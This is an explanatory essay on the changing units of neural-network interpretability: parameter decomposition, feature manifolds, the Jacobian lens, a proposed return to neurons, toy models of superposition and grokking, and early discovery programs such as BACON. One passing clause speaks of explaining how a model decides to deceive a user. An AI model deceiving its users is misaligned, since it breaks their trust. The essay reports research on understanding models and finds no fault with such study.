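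But the same matrix also divides into one piece per neuron, and those two pieces also add up to the original weights. To choose between such divisions, Braun and colleagues require that as few pieces as possible matter on any one input, and that the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the output. By the second requirement, both neuron pieces matter on a text about a car. Deleting both leaves the output at the correct value of 0, but deleting only one changes it to −2 or 2.

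The method learns a causal importance *g*, between 0 and 1, for each piece on each input. It then scales the piece by some number *m* between *g* and 1. The lower the importance, the more the piece can shrink, from not at all when *g* is 1 to completely when *g* is 0. If the importances are right, the output should barely change for any choice of *m* in that range.

There are far too many combinations to try them all. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), a 2025 version of the method, drew the values at random. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), also searches for the values that cause the largest error. In the small network, suppose both neuron pieces wrongly get an importance of 0 on a car text. The output is then 2m₁ − 2m₂ when it should be 0. Random values of m₁ and m₂ give an average error of ⅔, but the adversarial search sets one to 0 and the other to 1,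 which gives an error of 2. With thousands of pieces, random errors can largely cancel, so the gap could be much wider.

Two further terms in the training loss keep the pieces few and simple. One penalises high importances, and the other penalises pieces that matter on too many inputs. Without some pressure towards simplicity, the whole network would count as a single component. Braun and colleagues say they aren't confident that their measure of simplicity is the best.

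Braun, Sharkey and others introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. It worked on toy models, but each component had as many parameters as the whole network. SPD replaced these components with rank-one matrices. In May 2026, VPD extended the approach to a language model, splitting a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 subcomponents.

Braun and colleagues report that these pieces are about as interpretable as transcoder latents, split less, and give a better trade-off between how many pieces are active and how well they reproduce the model's output. The clearest gain is in attention layers, which consist of several parallel units called heads. Using VPD, they found computations spread over more than one head, which had been hard to describe with earlier methods. They also used the pieces to change by hand how the model predicts emoticons,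 and the edit had the effect they expected.

This is the strongest candidate for a new unit since sparse features. Researchers can state what a component is, measure it and use it to describe attention computations that span more than one head. The weak point is identity, because the method for grouping subcomponents into full components is new and the team rarely used it. Two laboratories could therefore agree on the subcomponents and still disagree about which mechanisms they belong to. The model also has only 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

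### Curves instead of directions

Another proposal is to keep studying activations but allow features to have more than one dimension. A feature manifold is a curved set of activations that represents a quantity. For the days of the week, the manifold is a circle with one point per day, spaced about 51 degrees apart.

No single direction can represent the days of the week as two directions can. If we measure how far each day lies along the direction that points at Monday, Monday scores 1, but Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, so this measurement can't tell them apart. With two directions, each day has its own pair of coordinates, and "two days later" is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day.

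An SAE can rebuild the circle perfectly by giving each day its own entry, and the sparsity penalty encourages this because only one code is then active at a time. Each of the seven entries would look clear and specific, but the codes would not show that Tuesday follows Monday. That information would be found only in the angles between the entries. Engels and others used such angles to group SAE entries and find circles automatically, so their measurement of the new unit depended on the old one.

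In October 2025, Wes Gurnee, Emmanuel Ameisen and other Anthropic researchers published a more detailed case in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives text as tokens, not characters, so it has to add up token lengths to find how many characters are already on the line. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits.

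The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count and found that the averages lie along a curve in a space of about six dimensions. On a straight line, the points for 40 and 41 characters would be very close together unless the line was extremely long, which would require very large activations. A curve that bends through several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with smaller activations. Sparse features had shown part of this structure. Each feature responded to a range of counts that overlapped with its neighbours' ranges, much as some cells in a rat's brain each respond to one area of a room.

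Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count relative to the curve for the line width, so the two line up when the count is a certain distance short of the width. Several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate of the space left, which later layers compare with the length of the next word. The researchers also found character strings, such as "@@", that disrupted the count and made the model break lines in the wrong place.

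Sparse features could describe the same steps, but it would take many separate interactions between features to describe one rotation. A new unit ought to simplify descriptions in this way. It is less clear that researchers can find manifolds for quantities they haven't thought of, as was also true of directions in 2020. The line-break team knew what to average over because they knew in advance that the model had to count characters.

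### Directions that lead to words

Most methods in this history try to reconstruct what a network stores or computes. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, starts instead from the model's vocabulary. Its Jacobian lens assigns each token a direction at each layer. Adding a little of that direction to the activations makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token immediately or later in the text.

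The lens works on the residual stream. Let *h* be the stream's list of numbers at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text. A small change to it alters the final layer's numbers at the same position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the table of those effects, with one entry for how much each final number changes per unit of change in each earlier number. The method averages this table over positions and a thousand prompts:

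J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

To read an activation, it multiplies by the averaged table and then applies the model's usual last step, which turns the final activations into a probability for each token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the matrix that gives each token a score, "norm" rescales the activations, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. This produces a ranked list of words. An older method, the logit lens, applies these same operations directly to earlier layers, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates. It often returns nonsense for early layers. The Jacobian lens corrects for changes between layers, though its readings are still mostly noise in the first third of the model.

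An activation's effect on a single prompt combines its general tendency to bring up a concept with how that prompt uses the concept. Averaging over many prompts leaves the general tendency. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the model only counted, but the lens listed words such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness" that did not appear in the answer.

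Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. The researchers use the term J-space for the activations that can be built from a small number of them, and in the main experiment they removed that part of the model's activations. The model still wrote fluently, understood its input and made many routine inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning when it couldn't write out the steps. In another experiment, the team trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and removing the related directions from the J-space undid most of the improvement. These results are good evidence that the directions do more than predict the next word.

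Each unit the lens finds is still a direction, so in that sense the lens is a new method for choosing directions rather than a new unit. It identifies units more consistently than an SAE does, because two laboratories with the same model and the same prompts will get the same direction for "halfway". It avoids reconstruction error by not trying to reconstruct everything, and most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. It also misses concepts that take more than one token to name, unless researchers extend it.

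Another Anthropic method, Natural Language Autoencoders (May 2026), turns an activation into a written description instead of using a fixed list of parts. It tests the description by rebuilding the activation from it.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by decomposing them. Over the past year, it has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. For that purpose, a partial reading of the right activations may be worth more than a complete dictionary of features.

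### The cat-and-car neuron, again

In October 2023, Anthropic said it had found "better units of analysis than individual neurons" (quoted in Willison, 2023). Three years later, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons by mistake. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, the company that published VPD. The essay, presented as a working hypothesis, reinterprets the examples that had persuaded many researchers, including Cammarata, that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

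One of them is the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55. *Zoom In* found no common element in the images it generated to excite this neuron. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata now distrusts those images. The network's training set has so many cats and dogs that a program looking for the strongest response tends to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron detects.

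Cammarata's team adjusted the program to stay closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and they also looked at what suppresses it. On this reading, the neuron detects V shapes. Fox faces, flames, the pointed fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it. This plausibly explains a strange collection of images, but people are good at finding a shape in a set of pictures after the fact. A more direct test would be to show the neuron plain V shapes and vary their angle, as the 2020 team did for curve detectors.

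The other example, the car detector that feeds into dog neurons, matters more because it led the *Zoom In* team to the idea of superposition. Cammarata's team used agents to trace this circuit and ablate parts of it. As 高 reports, they concluded that the "dog neurons" respond to any object that faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, including a car seen from the front. Cammarata adds that no later neuron recovers the supposed hidden car signal from the combination, and knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. If they are right, superposition loses its best-known supporting observation, although it remains mathematically true that a layer has room for many nearly perpendicular directions.

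### Networks that grow tidier

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the network the two old examples came from, because reinterpreting those examples would not show that neurons are good units in general. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. In the retrained network, which had the same size and training data but used design improvements from later networks, 99–100% were. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had neurons for wider categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had a neuron for each kind.

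The squeeze on one layer is probably the best evidence in the essay. According to 高, Cammarata took a layer of InceptionV1 with 480 neurons, cut it to 10 and trained the network from scratch. Superposition seems to predict that the ten neurons would each detect several unrelated features. Instead, one neuron detected curves and loops, replacing ten former curve detectors, and two others detected round shapes. A defender of superposition could reply that curves appear in almost every photograph, and that the hypothesis only predicts sharing between features that rarely occur together. Squeezing a layer that detects rarer things would distinguish better between the two views.

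Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and acquires related ones, which lead to further ones. In a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron responded to two unrelated things.

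This idea has a weakness, because a chain of associations can link almost any two concepts. For example, cats lead to lions, and lions to the badge on a Peugeot. But the hypothesis can be tested by checking the order of events in training. The intermediate step should appear before the distant one, and a neuron that went straight from "iy" to something remote would be evidence against the hypothesis. Cammarata says the pattern has held wherever the team has watched neurons grow.

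The essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. About 90% of what it calls neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The two figures measure different things. Many modern neurons can output both positive and negative numbers, and a pole is one of these two sides. A neuron that responds to boats when positive and to tax law when negative would count as two poles with one job each, so saying that 90% of poles have one job is a weaker claim than saying that 90% of neurons do. Cammarata also says that the share depends on what counts as one thing and, like Bricken and colleagues' score of 0, on how far below the strongest activations one looks.

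Agents made this much checking practical. The essay describes the programme as ordinary science on the network's own parts, with experiments "at agentic scale". But the agents studied a unit that engineers had built into the network, and someone who had spent years thinking about one strange neuron decided to look at that unit again.

### The technical companion

The technical paper promised in the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November. It sets out three ways in which neurons could have failed as units. They might have no identifiable role, they might have too many roles to summarise, or they might fire in ways that no description predicts. The team tested for each in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many groups of neurons.

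The researchers first zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Finally, research agents wrote descriptions of neurons and ran experiments to test them. Given only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from its description undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo.

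Random text is an easy comparison for a Colorado neuron, since a random passage rarely has much to do with Colorado. The 73% is more impressive because the simulation has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token. The paper's claims are more cautious than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and their descriptions work best when neurons fire strongly.

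The criterion for a good neuron has changed as well. In 2023, researchers asked whether the texts that activate a neuron have something in common. Tigges and colleagues ask mainly what the neuron does in the computation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) make the same change in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. One neuron they studied in a Llama model fires for both a password-cracking tool and a question about the Gospels. These inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. They used the Jacobian lens to read such outputs, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

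*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by the same researchers, reports that neurons also did fairly well in practical tests. Neurons selected without further training generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

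### Objections to the return

The first critics responded to the essay before the companion appeared. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their views from a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

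The measurements in the companion address part of Potts's complaint but do little to address Hilton's, because a label for every neuron would still leave most of the computation unexplained. Knowing that one neuron adds "John" does not explain how a model plans an essay or decides to deceive a user. Cammarata conceded in the same report that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

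Some behaviours depend on combinations of neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the output together in Llama-3.1-8B, across ten million prompts. One group has six neurons in six different layers, and it makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing the six changed the model's predictions drastically. When the researchers instead kept the six, plus four neurons that are always active, and deleted all the other neurons in those layers, the predictions barely changed. The natural unit for this rule seems to be the group rather than the single neuron.

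Large models may also use too many neurons to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the companion's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed more neurons on each token, though a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. An explanation with 286,000 parts is too long for anyone to read, even if each part is clear. The number grew much less in some other families, such as IBM's Granite, where it rose 1.4-fold.

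The post also points out that Goodfire's figure left out neurons that the model uses on every token. When those neurons are counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, which is still sparse but less strikingly so than the 7.8% in the companion paper.

Some of the disagreement may be about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, because saving space matters more in the residual stream and packing features together everywhere would create too much interference. One piece of evidence is that VPD found fewer active subcomponents in the MLPs than neurons, whereas heavy compression of features should produce more subcomponents than neurons. Neurons could then be good units inside MLPs, while directions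 or manifolds would still be needed to describe what passes between layers. This seems the most likely resolution, though the subcomponent count comes from one small model.

### Dating the changes of unit

The table below lists each change so far and the problem that came before it. The dates depend on judgement. For example, Tigges and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on neurons that respond to unrelated inputs, and counting from that paper would add more than a year to the first interval. The Jacobian lens is mostly a change of method. The last row lists the mode because it is the new part of the Goodfire paper, while the neuron is an old unit. People proposed all seven units, though research agents helped with the last by writing and testing descriptions of neurons.

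| Problem with existing units | New unit | Time between | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron responds to cats and cars (November 2017) | Direction, with superposition (March 2020) | 2 years 4 months | Olah and colleagues, using an older idea |
| No way to list directions that nobody had thought of (March 2020) | Sparse feature (October 2023) | 3 years 7 months | Bricken and colleagues; Cunningham and others in parallel |
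| Sparse features describe states and not computations (October 2023) | Transcoder latent (January 2024) | 3 months | Anthropic and another group; Dunefsky and colleagues tested it in detail |
| Features split as the dictionary grows (October 2023) | Parameter component (January 2025) | 1 year 3 months | Braun, Sharkey and others |
| Days of the week form a circle (May 2024) | Feature manifold (May 2024) | None; same paper | Engels and others |
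| The logit lens gives nonsense for early layers (2020) | Jacobian-lens direction (July 2026) | About 6 years | Researchers at Anthropic |
| Neurons respond to texts with no shared meaning (November 2017) | Neuron mode (November 2026) | 9 years | Tigges and colleagues |

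## How did toy models help people invent these concepts?

Nobody has a correct list of the parts of a large language model, so researchers can't use one to settle disagreements about its units. They often work out their ideas first in a toy model, a small network or synthetic dataset simple enough that they know the right description or can derive it. Researchers used toy models to develop superposition from a guess into a theory, and they developed parameter decomposition on toy models before trying it on a language model.

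### A network with too little room

When *Zoom In* proposed superposition in 2020, the main evidence was one circuit in an image classifier. It wasn't clear that training would ever produce superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out to show that it could. They knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration.

They couldn't start from the features of a real network, because nobody knew what those were, so they made some up. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is 0 with probability *S*, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. It also has an importance *I*, which sets how much an error on that feature counts. The network has to squeeze the *n* numbers into a shorter list *h* and then recover them:

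h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The table of weights *W* has one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the compressed layer. Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, so the network reads each feature back along the direction it was stored in. The constants in *b* are called biases. ReLU is the usual name for the rule, used in the cat-and-car network, that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes this loss as small as possible on average:

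loss = I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

When Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of differing importance and only two dimensions to store them in, the result depended on how sparse the features were. If the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions. With five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, it stored all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were.

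### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features and a single number *h*, shows why. To keep the arithmetic short, let each feature be 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. The network can store both features by giving them weights of 1 and −1, with no bias. Then *h* is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

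| Features on | Probability | h | Outputs | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| first only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| both | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The network is wrong only when both features are on, because they cancel and it outputs 0 for each. The expected error is therefore 2p². If the network instead stores the first feature with a weight of 1 and ignores the second, it has an error of 1 whenever the second feature is on, so the expected error is *p*. Sharing is better when 2p² is less than *p*, which means *p* is below one half. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.10 with only one feature stored.

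Without the ReLU, sharing would never reduce the error. If only the first feature were on, the second output would be −1 instead of 0, and the expected error would be 2p, twice the expected error of storing one feature.

As features become rarer, the best weights jump directly from (1, 0) to (1, −1) at *p* = ½. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, and they found similar jumps when they trained real networks with two features and one dimension. The threshold also depends on importance. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much as errors on the first, dropping the second feature gives a loss of 0.1*p* and sharing the dimension gives a loss of 1.1*p*². Sharing is then better only when *p* is below about 0.09.

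Allowing a bias also moves the threshold. A network that ignores the second feature can then always answer *p* for it instead of 0, which lowers the error from *p* to p(1 − p). Sharing without a bias then has the lower error only when *p* is below one third. A fairer comparison lets sharing use a bias too. With the weights still fixed at 1 and −1, the best bias lowers the error of sharing to 2p²(1 − p)/(1 − p + p²), and the threshold becomes about 0.38. For rare features, sharing has the lower error in all of these versions.

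Researchers already used directions as a unit of analysis in 2020, so the toy model did not introduce a new unit, but it changed what people worked on by showing when a network should overlap its directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) credits the toy models with prompting the effort to recover overlapping features by dictionary learning, which led to sparse autoencoders.

### Adding on a circle

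Elhage and colleagues knew what they were looking for. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, by contrast, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found a mechanism they had not designed. They trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, which here means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and giving the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37.

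The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised them but failed on the rest, which it learned to answer only after around 10,000 passes through the data. Other researchers had reported this delayed jump, called grokking, in 2022. It was puzzling because it could not be foreseen from the network's performance on its training data.

The first clue was that activations throughout the network rose and fell at regular intervals as the input numbers increased. A Fourier transform, which rewrites a pattern as a sum of waves, showed that the network relied on waves of only five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

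For a frequency *k*, the network places each number *a* on a circle at an angle of 2πka/113. Adding *b* then amounts to rotating by *b*'s angle, and the network does this with the school identity cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v. It scores each possible answer *c* by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which equals 1 when *c* is right. One frequency is not enough in practice. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, almost a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Adding the scores for all five frequencies puts the right answer clearly ahead.

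Nanda and colleagues found that the network did no better than chance without the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed all the others. They also tested the network with only the five frequencies, and without them, at each stage of training. The circular mechanism grew steadily before accuracy jumped, and the jump came as training removed the memorised answers.

A Fourier component meets the standard for a new unit better than most candidates so far. Two laboratories can agree that they have found the same frequency, they can measure it with a Fourier transform, and it explains why a gradual process looked sudden. The mathematics is two centuries old, but researchers in this history have often borrowed their concepts. The unit's weakness is its narrow range. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes Fourier transforms as elegant but specific to modular addition, and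 tries to extend the account to other operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list.

The researchers knew the right answer to every sum, but not how the network computed it. They could therefore check any proposed mechanism on all possible inputs without deciding in advance what its parts should be.

### Testing a new unit on an old toy

A third use of toy models was to test methods of parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into pieces. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tried their method on several small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew, including the one built by Elhage and colleagues.

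In the two-feature case, the weights (1, −1) split into (1, 0) for the first feature and (0, −1) for the second. A method for finding mechanisms should at least recover those pieces. But each feature has one direction and one piece of the weights, so this toy model can't show whether directions or pieces are the better unit.

Researchers could also tune a method until it produced the known answer. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the earlier version, APD, found the right mechanisms only within a very narrow range of settings. One setting was the number of pieces expected to be active on each input, which nobody would normally know for a real network. Their version removed that setting and worked on harder toy models.

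The toy models also hid how hard it is to group small pieces into whole mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that grouping was easy in their toy models because they already knew the groups. Grouping became a weak point when Goodfire applied the method to a language model.

One toy model turned out not to contain the phenomenon it was designed to show. It was meant to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 inputs using only 50 neurons, so the neurons would have to share the work. The trained network had a lower average error than the 0.0833 per input that results from computing 50 outputs perfectly and ignoring the other 50.

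In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a leak in the network's design, which mixed a little of each input into the others' outputs. The neurons were lowering the error by partly correcting for this leak. When the researchers removed it, the network no longer beat 0.0833. When they continued training a network without the leak it had originally trained with, its advantage disappeared immediately.

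Bushnaq and colleagues had counted this network among their successes. The pieces they found may still describe it accurately, but it was a poor test of whether the method can handle neurons that share computations. Researchers have since changed the loss so that large errors count for more, and this produced a version of the network whose neurons do seem to share computations.

### What carried over to real models

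Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear" what to generalise to real networks. They suspected that some of the shapes they found, such as pentagons and tetrahedra, were specific to the toy model.

The circles from modular addition have carried over fairly well to language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models a language model's representation of a number as a generalised helix, with circular parts that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The helix also has a straight part that grows with the number. The toy model didn't need a straight part, because addition modulo 113 wraps around from 112 to 0.

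But finding a circle in a language model does not show that the model uses the toy's algorithm for addition. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) argues that models with similar periodic representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in the structure they have learned to use.

Interference weights are a more recent case. In the two-feature network, WᵀW links each feature to the other with a strength of −1. These unwanted links exist because the features share a dimension, and they cause the error when both features are on. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for similar links in a one-layer transformer trained on text. Their group had already studied them in a toy model, where they knew which circuit the network was meant to learn. They didn't know this for the text model, so they scored each link by how strongly it affects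 the output and whether it helps or hurts. The text model is still very small, but keeping the concept and replacing the part of the measurement that depended on knowing the circuit is a reasonable way to move beyond a toy.

Superposition is the hardest case to judge. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact. They point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, so the success of sparse autoencoders on language models is weaker confirmation than it once seemed.

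The toy model could not have settled this, because it assumes the shortage of room it is used to study. It shows what a network does when it has more features than dimensions. Linsefors, whose doubts about superposition in neurons come partly from working on toy models, expects compression elsewhere only in networks that are close to full capacity. A network with spare capacity does not need to overlap its features.

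The toy model also leaves out the main alternative to superposition, which is that networks short of neurons merge related concepts into broader ones, as Cammarata argues real networks do. In the model's basic version, the features are independent and the loss scores each one separately, so the network has no related concepts to merge. The model is therefore good evidence that superposition can happen, but weak evidence that it explains the polysemantic neurons that prompted the idea.

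Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions an assumption behind this work. In the toy model, a stronger feature gives a longer step in the same direction, and two features together give the sum of their steps. Hewitt trained a single list of numbers that, when added to a language model's activations, steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found two lists that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one.

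These are clear counterexamples to the rule that a direction has one meaning. However, Hewitt trained the lists to behave this way, so while they show that a model can respond to a direction in a complicated way, they provide much less evidence about how it stores the concepts it learned by itself.

### The answer key

Toy models are well suited to research agents because an agent can train the two-feature network in seconds, test a modular-addition network on every possible input, and get a score without waiting for a person to read the results. Claude has worked to improve sparse autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark that applies the same idea to larger synthetic data.

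The known answer has to be written in some unit, which is a problem when an agent uses a different one. In the two-feature network, the answer key lists two features with directions 1 and −1. Suppose an agent reports instead that the network stores one quantity with three values: the first feature alone, the second alone, and everything else. This describes *h* exactly, including for inputs where both features are on (1% of the total at p = 0.1), where the two-feature account fails. A program that counts correctly recovered features would still give the agent a lower score.

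The key can be defended, because the network was trained to output two features, and describing it in terms of two features explains why its weights are 1 and −1. But this is an argument for one description over another, and anyone who computes a score from the key has already chosen the two-feature description.

Even the answer key for the toy model of superposition is defined in terms of neurons, the unit that features were meant to replace. Elhage and colleagues considered several definitions of a feature, but while writing they had in mind a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. They treated the synthetic inputs as the neurons of that imaginary larger network.

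Modular addition shows that the problem remains even when the network is fully solved. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reviews the descriptions that followed the one by Nanda and colleagues. Some networks seemed to average two positions on the circle, a mechanism named "pizza", instead of adding the angles, which was named "clock". Other researchers, studying networks that combine reorderings of a list, described the parts as cosets, which are sets of elements that a coarser division treats as equivalent. For example, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets for remainders after division by 6.

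Since 113 is prime, its remainders do not divide into smaller cosets of equal size, so McCracken and colleagues define an approximate coset, a run of numbers that a neuron treats as similar. At frequency 14, numbers that are 8 apart are neighbours on the circle, so 20, 28 and 36 belong to one run. Each neuron responds when the answer falls in its run, and neurons with different frequencies together narrow the answer down. Similarly, any number below 91 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. On their account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out this procedure.

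If someone had built a benchmark from the solved network in 2023, with the five frequencies as the answer key, an agent would have scored full marks for returning those frequencies but scored badly for returning approximate cosets. Two years later, McCracken and colleagues used approximate cosets to bring several competing accounts together.

Scoring an agent against an answer key can also discourage it from checking the key. Bhagat and colleagues made their discovery by asking why a network performed better than it should have. An agent rewarded for recovering the network's supposed mechanisms would have had no reason to ask this, and a good score would have made the question seem unnecessary.

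It would be better to give agents a network with a known task and an unknown mechanism, as Nanda and colleagues had. Agents could then be scored on their predictions, such as what the network will output after someone removes part of it. The score would still depend partly on the choice of unit. A complete copy of the network would predict every output without explaining any of them, so the score would also have to reward short descriptions, and the length of a description depends on what counts as one part. "Five frequencies" is short if a frequency counts as one part, but long if the agent has to list 113 values for every wave. The task would also need to be new, because current language models have been trained on text about the circle.

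## Could earlier discovery programs form their own concepts?

A language model that rediscovers a known concept may only be recalling it from its training data. Since the 1970s, researchers have also built programs to rediscover laws of physics and ideas in mathematics, and the older ones were not trained on text. Their code and input contain everything they started with, so we can separate what the programmers supplied from what the programs added.

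### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON was a series of programs that Pat Langley began in the late 1970s and developed with Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow. *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery* (Langley and Zytkow, 1988) describes its three basic rules. If two quantities rise together, BACON forms their ratio. If one rises as the other falls, it forms their product. If a quantity hardly varies, it proposes a law that the quantity is constant. BACON then treats each new ratio or product like a measured quantity, so it can build further terms from it.

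Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun, *D*, to the time it takes to go round, *P*. Here are four planets, with distances in multiples of the Earth's and times in years:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.810 | 1.235 | 1.000 |
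| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

D and P rise together, so BACON forms the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P. That product rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which stays within 0.3% of 1.

The program's rules contain no astronomy, and the programmers didn't supply the formula D³/P². But any program that can multiply and divide its inputs could reach that formula, and the programmers chose the inputs. Including distance from the Sun gave the program a lot of help. An observer on Earth sees only where the planets appear in the sky, and nobody would think to tabulate their distances from the Sun without already suspecting that they orbit it.

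### A number for each wire

BACON.4, from 1980, could also introduce what its makers called intrinsic properties, which are numbers that belong to a particular object or substance, such as its mass. Langley, Bradshaw and Simon (1982) show how this works in the next version, BACON.5, in *Data-Driven and Expectation-Driven Discovery of Empirical Laws*, using calculated data for an electrical circuit. The program is given only labels for the battery and wire in the circuit, and it can measure only the current.

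| Wire | Current, battery A | Current, battery B | B ÷ A | Current, battery C | C ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3.476 | 3.978 | 1.144 | 5.563 | 1.600 |
| Y | 4.876 | 5.580 | 1.144 | 7.803 | 1.600 |
| Z | 3.059 | 3.501 | 1.144 | 4.895 | 1.600 |

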